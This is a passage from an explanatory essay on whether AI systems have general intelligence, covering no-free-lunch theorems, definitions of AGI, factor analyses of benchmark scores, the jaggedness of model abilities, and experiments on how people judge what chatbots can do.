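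Different kinds of real data also share some of this simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a meaningless picture, and gave the pictures to a type of neural network designed for photographs. The networks still made good predictions, which the researchers attribute almost entirely to a preference for simple patterns. A learner with that preference can do well on many problems that seem unrelated, but the same preference makes it do badly on patterns that people almost never meet.

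A second kind of theorem doesn't depend on averages. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, someone can write another program that runs the first one and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The first program will get every digit wrong, but a learner that uses the same method as the second program will get them all right. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes the general result that every learner fails at some tasks at which other learners succeed. So no single learning program can learn everything computable, even with unlimited time. Hassabis can still maintain that a brain with unlimited memory could run any one of these programs.

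The theorems therefore rule out universal ability but not broad ability. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) correctly concludes that any claim of general learning presupposes some range of tasks. That is a reason to state the range, but not to give up the word "general", which doesn't have to mean "universal".

### A proposed replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by which tasks count and by whether the AI must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. The tasks may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and reject all the well-known ones on those grounds.

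| Definition | Learning or doing? | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Doing | Not feasible, because no finite system could be good in all computable environments |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Doing | Not consistent, because human abilities aren't general |
| Chollet: acquiring skills efficiently | Learning | Not consistent, because Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense" |
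| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Doing | Not possible to assess, because the set of tests would keep growing |

The distinction between learning and doing is sound, as Aguilera Briones also found. The objections are less convincing. Legg and Hutter's definition is a measure, and it can work even if no system reaches the maximum score. Their formula also gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem about equal weights doesn't apply to it. The charge of inconsistency is mostly a complaint about the word "general", and would disappear if Hendrycks and colleagues called their target "human breadth".

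Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*: AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks has fewer for each. They therefore think that different systems should handle protein folding and laundry, for example.

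The proposal has the advantage of not penalizing a system for skills it lacks but could soon learn. However, Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined, so someone still has to decide how to weight different tasks, for example when one system learns languages faster and another learns laboratory work faster. The target is also at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, since it covers every task that humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues also acknowledge that resources spent on one task can help with another when the tasks have something in common.

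### Is a rough summary good enough?

Most people who call one system more intelligent than another don't believe in an exact scale. They can reply that intelligence is like health. If one woman has asthma and another has a bad back, there may be no fact about which is healthier, but both are healthier than a man in intensive care. A surgeon also learns something useful from hearing that a patient is in poor health. Athletic ability is similar. The decathlon scores ten events with a formula that somebody had to choose. A different formula might change who wins a close contest, but it would not put a casual jogger ahead of an Olympic decathlete.

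*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, applies this kind of reasoning to minds. It argues that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in practical power, as between people and chimpanzees. That is a good reason to keep rough comparisons. But people beat chimpanzees at most of the things that give a species power, so the example doesn't show how to compare two minds that are each better at half of them.

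*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* objects that we have to break up the concept of intelligence for AI models because these models combine several distinct functions. But a single concept is still a useful summary if those functions tend to be good or bad together. We talk about a person's health, for example, even though the body combines distinct organs.

We can work out how useful. Suppose a test gives ten scores with the same spread, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The average then accounts for this fraction of the variation in each score:

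(1 + 9*r*) ÷ 10

If *r* is 0, the average accounts for only 10%, simply because each score makes up a tenth of it. This rises to 55% if *r* is 0.5 and 91% if *r* is 0.9. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the abilities are weakly correlated. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, but that alone doesn't show that the scores of machines, or of a mixed group of people and machines, will do so.

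Researchers could also rank systems under many plausible sets of weights. The charge of arbitrariness would be much weaker if the order hardly changed, but if it kept changing, an overall ranking would mostly reflect the choices of whoever set the weights. The harder test is to score systems on one set of tasks and then have someone else pick new tasks of a different kind. If the overall score predicts the new results about as well as the full list of separate scores does, it is good enough for making such predictions.

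Oldenburg and colleagues observe that a realist takes rising scores on many benchmarks as progress towards one general capacity, while a pluralist takes them as separate improvements at separate tasks, so the scores don't settle which view is right. A more informative test would be to train a model on one kind of task and see whether it improves at an unrelated kind. Testing the claim that specialized systems will outperform broad ones requires a different experiment, in which one of each is given the same budget and both are compared on the specialized system's own task.

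## Whether strength in one sense predicts strength in another

An accountancy firm that hires a physics graduate assumes that people who are good at physics are usually good at learning accountancy. Someone who trusts a theorem-prover's tax advice makes a similar assumption about machines. Measurements, rather than definitions, can settle whether these assumptions are true, and psychologists have been collecting measurements for over a century.

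### How psychologists calculate g

People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at picturing how a shape would look when rotated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern across very different mental tests and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, was responsible. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on such tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

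There are several ways to calculate g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, uses a simple one called principal component analysis:

1. Convert each score into standard deviations above or below the average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. About two-thirds of people are usually within one standard deviation of the average.)
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
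3. Find the weights, with squares that add up to 1, that make people's weighted totals vary as much as possible.
4. Use those weights to add up each person's scores. The total is the person's score for g.

Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.6 with arithmetic and 0.5 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates at 0.4 with puzzles. The weights are then 0.61 for vocabulary, 0.58 for arithmetic and 0.54 for puzzles. Vocabulary gets the largest weight because it correlates most strongly with the other two. A woman who is two standard deviations above average in vocabulary, one above in arithmetic and average at puzzles has a weighted total of 1.8, which puts her about 1.3 standard deviations above average for g. In this example, g accounts for 67% of the variation in the three scores. With the larger sets of tests that psychologists use, the figure is typically 40% to 50%.

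One weighted total summarises people's test scores fairly well, but psychologists still dispute whether the scores correlate because of a single capacity. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that they could correlate because different tests draw on some of the same skills. If the mind had 100 small, unrelated skills and each test drew on 50 of them at random, two tests would share about 25 skills. Their scores would then correlate at about 0.5, much as real test scores do, without any general ability.

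Believers in a real general ability can reply that independently built sets of tests give almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, but Thomson's small skills could produce this too. If each set contained 20 tests, nearly every skill would count about equally in both totals, and the totals would correlate at about 0.95. Another possibility is that abilities help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns facts that make the next book easier.

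An employer choosing among ordinary applicants can ignore this dispute, because the correlation holds for people like them whatever its cause. The cause matters much more for conclusions about machines. If people's scores are correlated because of how human skills overlap or develop, a machine that works differently may not show the same pattern.

### Work and reasoning errors

For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between mental test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31.

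The two estimates differ mainly in how they correct for hiring. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores are close together, and the correlation between scores and job performance is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Earlier researchers had raised their estimates to allow for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that the correction was too large, because most of the studies had tested people already in their jobs, whom employers had often chosen by other means. Some psychologists still defend larger corrections.

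Even the lower correlation is useful to an employer. If a firm hired only people who scored above average, about 60% of them would be above average at the job, compared with 50% if it hired at random. With a correlation of 0.51, 67% would be. But doing a job well takes both competence and care, so these correlations don't show how well test scores predict each one separately.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied mistakes more directly in a 2008 paper. They compared university students' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, with their answers to problems that often mislead people. In one problem, a disease threatened 600 people. Some students read that a programme would save 200 of them, and others read that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. The wording affected the choices of students with high SAT scores about as much as those of other students.

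High scorers did better on some of the other problems, such as judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is obviously false. Stanovich and West argue, roughly, that ability helps most when people realise they need to stop and think. In the disease problem each student saw only one wording, so they had no cue to do so. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a much broader test of rational thinking, and its total score correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. So how well ability predicts freedom from error depends heavily on which errors we count.

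When two abilities correlate only modestly, people who are exceptional at one are usually much closer to average at the other. To estimate someone's standing on the second ability, in standard deviations, we multiply her standing on the first by the correlation. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and a woman is three standard deviations above average on the first ability, as about one person in 740 is. We should expect her to be only 0.9 standard deviations above average on the second, or better than about 82% of people. If both abilities follow a bell curve, about one in six people as exceptional as she is will be below average on the second.

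Her chance of also being three standard deviations above average on the second ability is only about 1.4%. That is still roughly ten times as high as for a random person, so brilliant people are more likely than most to be good at other things, though usually not equally brilliant at them.

### One factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have done the same kind of analysis on AI models, using benchmarks in place of mental tests. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on every pair of the 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation.

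Later studies with other models and benchmarks also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models, while Krakauer had complete scores for only 19. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used mostly harder and more varied benchmarks, including tests of operating a computer and understanding video.

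| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About 50% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and a smaller set of benchmarks tends to give a higher figure. But in all four studies, a model that did better than another on one benchmark was likely to do better on the rest.

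An earlier paper by Burnell and other colleagues, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), covered only 29 models and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51. So the three factors were not independent, and a more general factor might underlie them.

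Ilić and Gignac suggest that models' scores correlate more strongly than people's partly because models don't get tired, so researchers can give them very long tests that leave less to chance. On their shorter tests the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people. They also admit that their tests were narrow, since all of them used text and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

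Some of the lowest correlations in their data are between common sense and mathematics. In HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the task is to identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. HellaSwag scores correlated at only 0.37 with one set of elementary mathematics questions and 0.45 with another, but at 0.95 with a test of working out what a sentence refers to.

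These studies mostly measure accuracy, so they show little about whether a capable model is also consistent or can identify its likely errors. The measurements by Rabanser and colleagues are more relevant but less encouraging, because models' reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

### Why models' scores rise together

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can produce a strong correlation. Here are some invented scores:

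| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first model | 30 | 50 |
| 2023, second model | 50 | 30 |
| 2026, first model | 70 | 90 |
| 2026, second model | 90 | 70 |

Across all four models, mathematics and writing scores correlate at 0.6. But in each year the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, so the overall correlation would mislead someone choosing between two models from the same year.

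Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between them. It similarly warns that some benchmarks cover models released years apart, which nearly any test would put in the same order. Benchmarks that cover only recent models might disagree more.

To allow for differences in release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and measured how far each model was above or below the line. The main factor still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. So release dates don't fully explain the correlation between benchmarks, at least among these 19 models.

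Differences in size and spending could explain much of the rest. If one company spends ten times as much as another on a model released the same week, its model will probably score above the line on every benchmark. In the data from Ilić and Gignac, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers try to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

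Krakauer thinks the general factor hides specialization. When he removed it from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten pairs correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. But the method produces most of this negative correlation. With the general factor removed, a model that scores higher than expected on some benchmarks has to score lower than expected on others. With five benchmarks that carry about equal weight, the average correlation will be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like.

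Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming, at 0.53. This suggests that models have narrower groups of abilities, as people do, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one.

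Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor. At one end were models that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and at the other were models with the opposite profile. The most extreme models on the agent end were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on agents that write code. The factor was only borderline significant, and the models are now old.

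The difference between the two worlds matters when someone wants to use a model for a new task. If developers have already worked on both mathematics and tax, a model that is good at one will probably be good at the other in either world. But if nobody has trained models to value antique clocks, high scores in mathematics are a reason to expect good valuations in the deep world but not in the other. Epoch AI proposes testing which world we are in with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained models for, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

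### Mathematicians that struggle with T-shirts

The same models can be extremely good at some tasks and poor at others. GPT-6 Astra illustrates how wide the gap can be:

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Result |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| Corporate tax questions answered completely | 20.7% |
| Tasks with a two-armed robot | 19.6% |

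The robot result comes from a test by the robotics company XDOF, which the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). A model controls a real robot on 16 tasks and tries each 30 times. One task is to tip a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, and another is to pull a towel to bring a toy within reach. Before GPT-6.2 Astra, no model had spread out a T-shirt in 143 valid attempts.

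GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at that task and raised the overall success rate to 41.2%, from GPT-6 Astra's 19.6% two months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) let models practise ten household and industrial tasks in a simulation, keep the notes and code they had written, and then try the tasks in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra did better there, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Still, a person who failed at four household jobs in ten would not seem very competent, even if she had proved difficult theorems.

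Part of the difficulty may come from how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. An average adult can spread out a T-shirt without thinking, but she might also fail if she had to type instructions for each joint.

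The gap is also closing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) counts the tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. In November 2026 these made up 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots.

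Language models began with text and are now beating specialists at moving objects, which is some evidence for Epoch AI's deep world. But developers may have started training their models for robots, in which case the contingent world would explain the improvement just as well.

### Measuring jaggedness

The percentages for GPT-6 Astra are hard to compare, because 20% on a very difficult test may be better than 90% on an easy one. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing each score with people's scores on the same test. The method subtracts the human average from the model's score, divides by the human standard deviation, and caps the result, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme score can't dominate.

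Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's results. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything scores 0. When there are only two tests, the index is half the difference between the two results. Morris and colleagues give this example:

| | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 out of 15 | 64.2% | |
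| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2, or 1.99 above average | 41%, or 1.02 below average | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, or 2.29 above average | 75%, or 0.47 above average | 0.91 |

Gemini became less jagged by this measure because it improved more at the puzzles. However, Morris and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the method, and its numbers depend heavily on which people the models are compared with. AIME is a competition for pupils who are already very good at mathematics. If ordinary adults took it instead, both models would probably reach the cap of 3, and their indexes would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3.

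The index can also fall because the tests have become too easy. A model that answered every question correctly would score 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1. Its index would be 0.47, even if it were far better at mathematics than at visual puzzles. The best models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so researchers would need harder tests to tell how jagged those models are.

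Morris and colleagues call a model jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern. Uneven abilities alone aren't enough, since people have those too. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5's abilities were uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

A model's results can also vary within a single field. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from researchers at Apple, a maths problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025, all the models the researchers tested did substantially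 worse when problems included irrelevant details like this.

### Abstract puzzles and what users prefer

Skill at unfamiliar puzzles may not make a model more useful in general. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. Models that did better on ARC-AGI did not always get higher ratings. ARC-AGI scores also did not match performance on some practical tasks, such as answering questions and extracting names from text.

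Dhar and colleagues conclude from their graphs that scores on intelligence tests poorly predict general competence. The graphs support a weaker conclusion, because two rankings can disagree about many pairs of models and still agree overall, just as tall people are usually heavier than short people despite many exceptions. Voters may also prefer a friendly or well-organized answer to a slightly more accurate one, so their preferences are an imperfect measure of competence.

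A better reason not to rely on ARC-AGI scores alone is that developers can train specifically for such puzzles, as the ARC Prize Foundation itself found. The more a score reflects special training, the less well it predicts how the model will do at anything else.

### How scores can rise together and stay far apart

According to the Yale Review, people's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but with AI "this is not the case". The factor analyses find stronger correlations among models than among people, which seems to contradict this, but the two claims are about different comparisons.

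Imagine a school where the fastest runners are also the fastest swimmers. Running and swimming speeds are highly correlated, but every pupil is much slower in the water. The correlation depends on how far each pupil is from the school's average in each sport, so the difference between the two averages doesn't affect it. Similarly, if three models score 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics and 5, 15 and 30 at controlling robots, the correlation is 0.99, although even the best model fails at most of the robot tasks.

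People can also do much better on one test than on another, even when scores on the two are highly correlated. If two tests correlate at 0.5, about a third of people have scores on them that differ by more than one standard deviation. But people's scores are usually compared with other people's, so the average person is average on every test by definition. When models are compared with people, whole families of models can be far above the human average on one test and far below it on another.

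Linking premises about AI are therefore of two kinds. The first kind compares models, as in "if one model is better than another at mathematics, it is probably better at tax." The factor analyses give this kind some support, especially when one of the models is much newer or larger. The second kind is about how good a single model is, as in "if a model is excellent at mathematics, it is good at tax." A correlation across models can't support this kind without evidence about how well models do at tax.

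Even comparative predictions are unreliable among the best models, for the same reason that test scores predict less among employees whom a firm selected for high scores. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the general index in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But on the same organization's test with robot arms, it scored 75, behind GPT-6.2 Astra with 79 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 78, even though Sol was much cheaper and ranked below several other models on the general index. Small differences like these may also be partly noise. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that it is often unclear whether a leaderboard's ranking reflects real differences in ability.

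A new version of a model can also improve in one way and get worse in another. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis but worse presentation than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in long office assignments. The newer model may therefore not be the better choice for someone who needs clear slides.

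## How people judge what an AI can do from what they have seen it do

Most people decide whether to rely on a chatbot by asking it some questions and guessing from its answers what else it can do, not by looking up benchmark scores. Such guesses are usually right about people, since someone who can solve a quadratic equation can almost certainly add up a bill. Several experiments have tested whether people make the same guesses about machines, and whether doing so misleads them.

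### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023 on 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. They measured how hard each question was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong online. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, from those that nearly everyone could answer to those that most people got wrong.

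The researchers then asked 911 people how likely ChatGPT was to have answered particular questions correctly. On average, they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. Another 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, and as the questions got harder, their estimates fell about twice as steeply. So people expected ChatGPT to do better than a person but to struggle with the same questions. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

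Participants also saw how ChatGPT had answered one question and revised their prediction for another. A right answer to a hard question raised predictions by an estimated 13 points or so more than a right answer to an easy one, and a wrong answer to an easy question lowered them by an estimated 5 points or so more than a wrong answer to a hard one. But the difficulty of the question made no difference to what could be inferred from ChatGPT's answer, although a teacher would be right to take it into account when judging a pupil.

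Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit *human projection*, and describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ is between 0 and 1. If a problem's difficulty is 80 for people and 20 for the AI, someone with a λ of 0.5 will treat the difficulty as 50, and someone with a λ of 1 will treat it as 80.

Someone with a λ of 1 who also believes in a single underlying ability will never settle on dividing work between people and an AI, because if the AI does better than people at one kind of problem, she will conclude that it has more ability and should do better at every kind. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people, who assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or an AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. People succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on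 66% of both. Each participant then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind.

| Who does the problems | Easy ones right (of 10) | Hard ones right (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all of them | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does all of them | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

Half of the participants saw an AI called Morgan with a human-like logo, and its sample answers appeared on screen as if someone were typing them. The others read about a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

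The first difference is between 20 people and 9, so its size is very uncertain. An earlier round with 309 people also found that fewer gave the black box everything, but it didn't find that more made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that round hadn't realised which problems were hard for people, and in the second round they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

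### Odd mistakes

Some wrong answers are more understandable than others. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat doesn't help, but a person might misread the question that way. An answer about brands of baby food is equally useless and much stranger.

Dreyfuss and Raux used real exchanges from Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to an answer people have already checked. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers and then two useless ones. Half of the participants saw useless answers that were understandable, and the other half saw odd ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally unhelpful.

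Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after odd mistakes than after understandable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. When they could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen odd mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. The evidence about actual use is much weaker, because only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second used Dewey over the next three weeks.

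Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people can infer less about it from an odd mistake than they could about a person who made the same one. The participants could not have known that, and they had only five answers to judge by.

### From one question to the next

When people see an AI succeed at one task, they expect it to succeed at only some others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and following a story.

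For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether the other would be answered correctly. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, didn't affect their estimates for arithmetic. People were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one. The changes were regular enough that a program trained on most of the judgments could predict many of the rest. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time.

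A stronger model can do worse in use if its abilities don't follow the patterns people expect. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three. If she has 100 questions of each kind, it will get 200 right and 100 wrong. She would give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it would get all 100 right. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps, she is better off with the weaker model.

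Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, including GPT-4, the strongest. They scored how well people's expectations would match each model's answers, varying the weight given to the model's mistakes. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last at the strictest setting, meant for someone who uses a model only when she is at least 99% sure it will answer correctly.

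The second result is weak because the order of the models could be due to chance. The scores at that setting ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. They were based on 500 pairs of questions and on the program's predictions of what people would believe.

The strictest score is also a poor guide to how many mistakes a user would suffer. It depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and roughly measures how much people would doubt the model on them. A model doesn't score better for getting fewer questions wrong. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it gets wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. Suppose GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca 60. If users accepted wrong answers at those rates, they would accept about 12 from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca.

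People carry their general opinion of a system from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use what appeared to be one AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had written its answers in advance, with a fixed accuracy for each task. When people rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. As they saw its answers on the new task, they adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as they should have under probability theory.

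Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because real models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Someone who has just seen an AI do well at grammar has some reason to expect better travel plans from it. Users' slow learning is harder to defend, because it prolongs any mistake in their first guess.

Researchers can also infer too much from what they have seen a model do. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a 2026 paper on using language models in place of human participants, warns that a model may define a concept correctly and still fail a test that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model that can explain what a metaphor is may not recognise one.

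### Convincing explanations

A chatbot's explanation can look like evidence that its answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of how well people judge such explanations. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini to questions on academic subjects and general trivia, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

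Participants could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, but participants couldn't see those probabilities.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34, and the shortest version gave only the answer and a level of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and when these phrases matched the model's internal probability, people judged its answers more accurately.

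The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected more than that may have had a fair idea of how chatbots do on ordinary questions. But the choice of questions can't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Experts can be misled too. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which business consultants did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. According to a summary by Business Data Solutions, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 758 consultants took part. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, those who had it finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Another task, a business case that required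 combining a spreadsheet with interviews, was chosen to be too hard for GPT-4. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% solved it, compared with 60% and 71% in the two groups with GPT-4, one of which had also received advice on how to use it.

People often cite this result as an example of misplaced trust, and it probably is one. However, different consultants did the two kinds of task, so those who failed the business case had not watched GPT-4 succeed at the other tasks during the experiment. They may have trusted it because of earlier experience, or because its answer read well.

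People give up on a chatbot after two strange answers but accept many wrong ones, probably because they can see the mistake only in the strange ones. Anyone can tell that baby food is not a car seat, but few people can check an answer about physics. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which people accepted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and reported more confidence even after the AI had made mistakes. A system whose mistakes are all hard to spot could therefore seem more free from error than one that makes fewer but more obvious ones.

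### How much has changed since

All the real models in these experiments are old. Current ones would probably get nearly all of the school mathematics questions right, so the people who gave ChatGPT a 65% chance on the hardest questions would now be far too pessimistic, though about right on the easiest. People's habits may also have changed as they have had more practice with chatbots, which is why Vafa and colleagues recommended repeating their survey over time. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues is recent, and its results depend less on the date because the answers were scripted.

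People will continue to have trouble judging what else an AI can do from what they have seen it do as long as machines' strengths differ from ours. Someone who had seen only GPT-6 Astra's mathematics, for example, would probably have overestimated how well it could control a robot.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that projection is irrational. A new user knows very little about an AI and can at least start from what people find hard. Someone who assumed nothing would have to test every task separately, and might take so long that she missed the benefits. Projection does the most harm when a user keeps relying on it after seeing evidence against it.

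### Does the word "intelligence" mislead people?

These experiments show that people's expectations of AI are often wrong, but not that the word "intelligence" causes these errors. Vafa and colleagues never told participants that the model was intelligent, and people generalized from its answers anyway. Dreyfuss and Raux explained to everyone in the ChatGPT group what artificial intelligence was, so the phrase can't account for differences within that group. The influence may also run the other way, with people using one word for several abilities because they already expect them to go together.

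In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 270 Reddit users in the United States a post with an AI assistant beside it. For some users, the assistant only summarised the post, while for others it also labelled the topic and checked facts. People noticed the extra functions but did not reliably rate the assistant as more intelligent. Adding a short rationale for its output made no reliable difference either.

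In the study by Mao and colleagues, people who rated the assistant as more intelligent also rated it as more competent, more principled and more concerned for their interests. Thinking it intelligent may have led them to credit it with the other qualities, though an intelligent assistant need not be a kind one. But the study did not vary how intelligent people thought the assistant was, so it is also possible that people who simply liked it rated it highly on everything.

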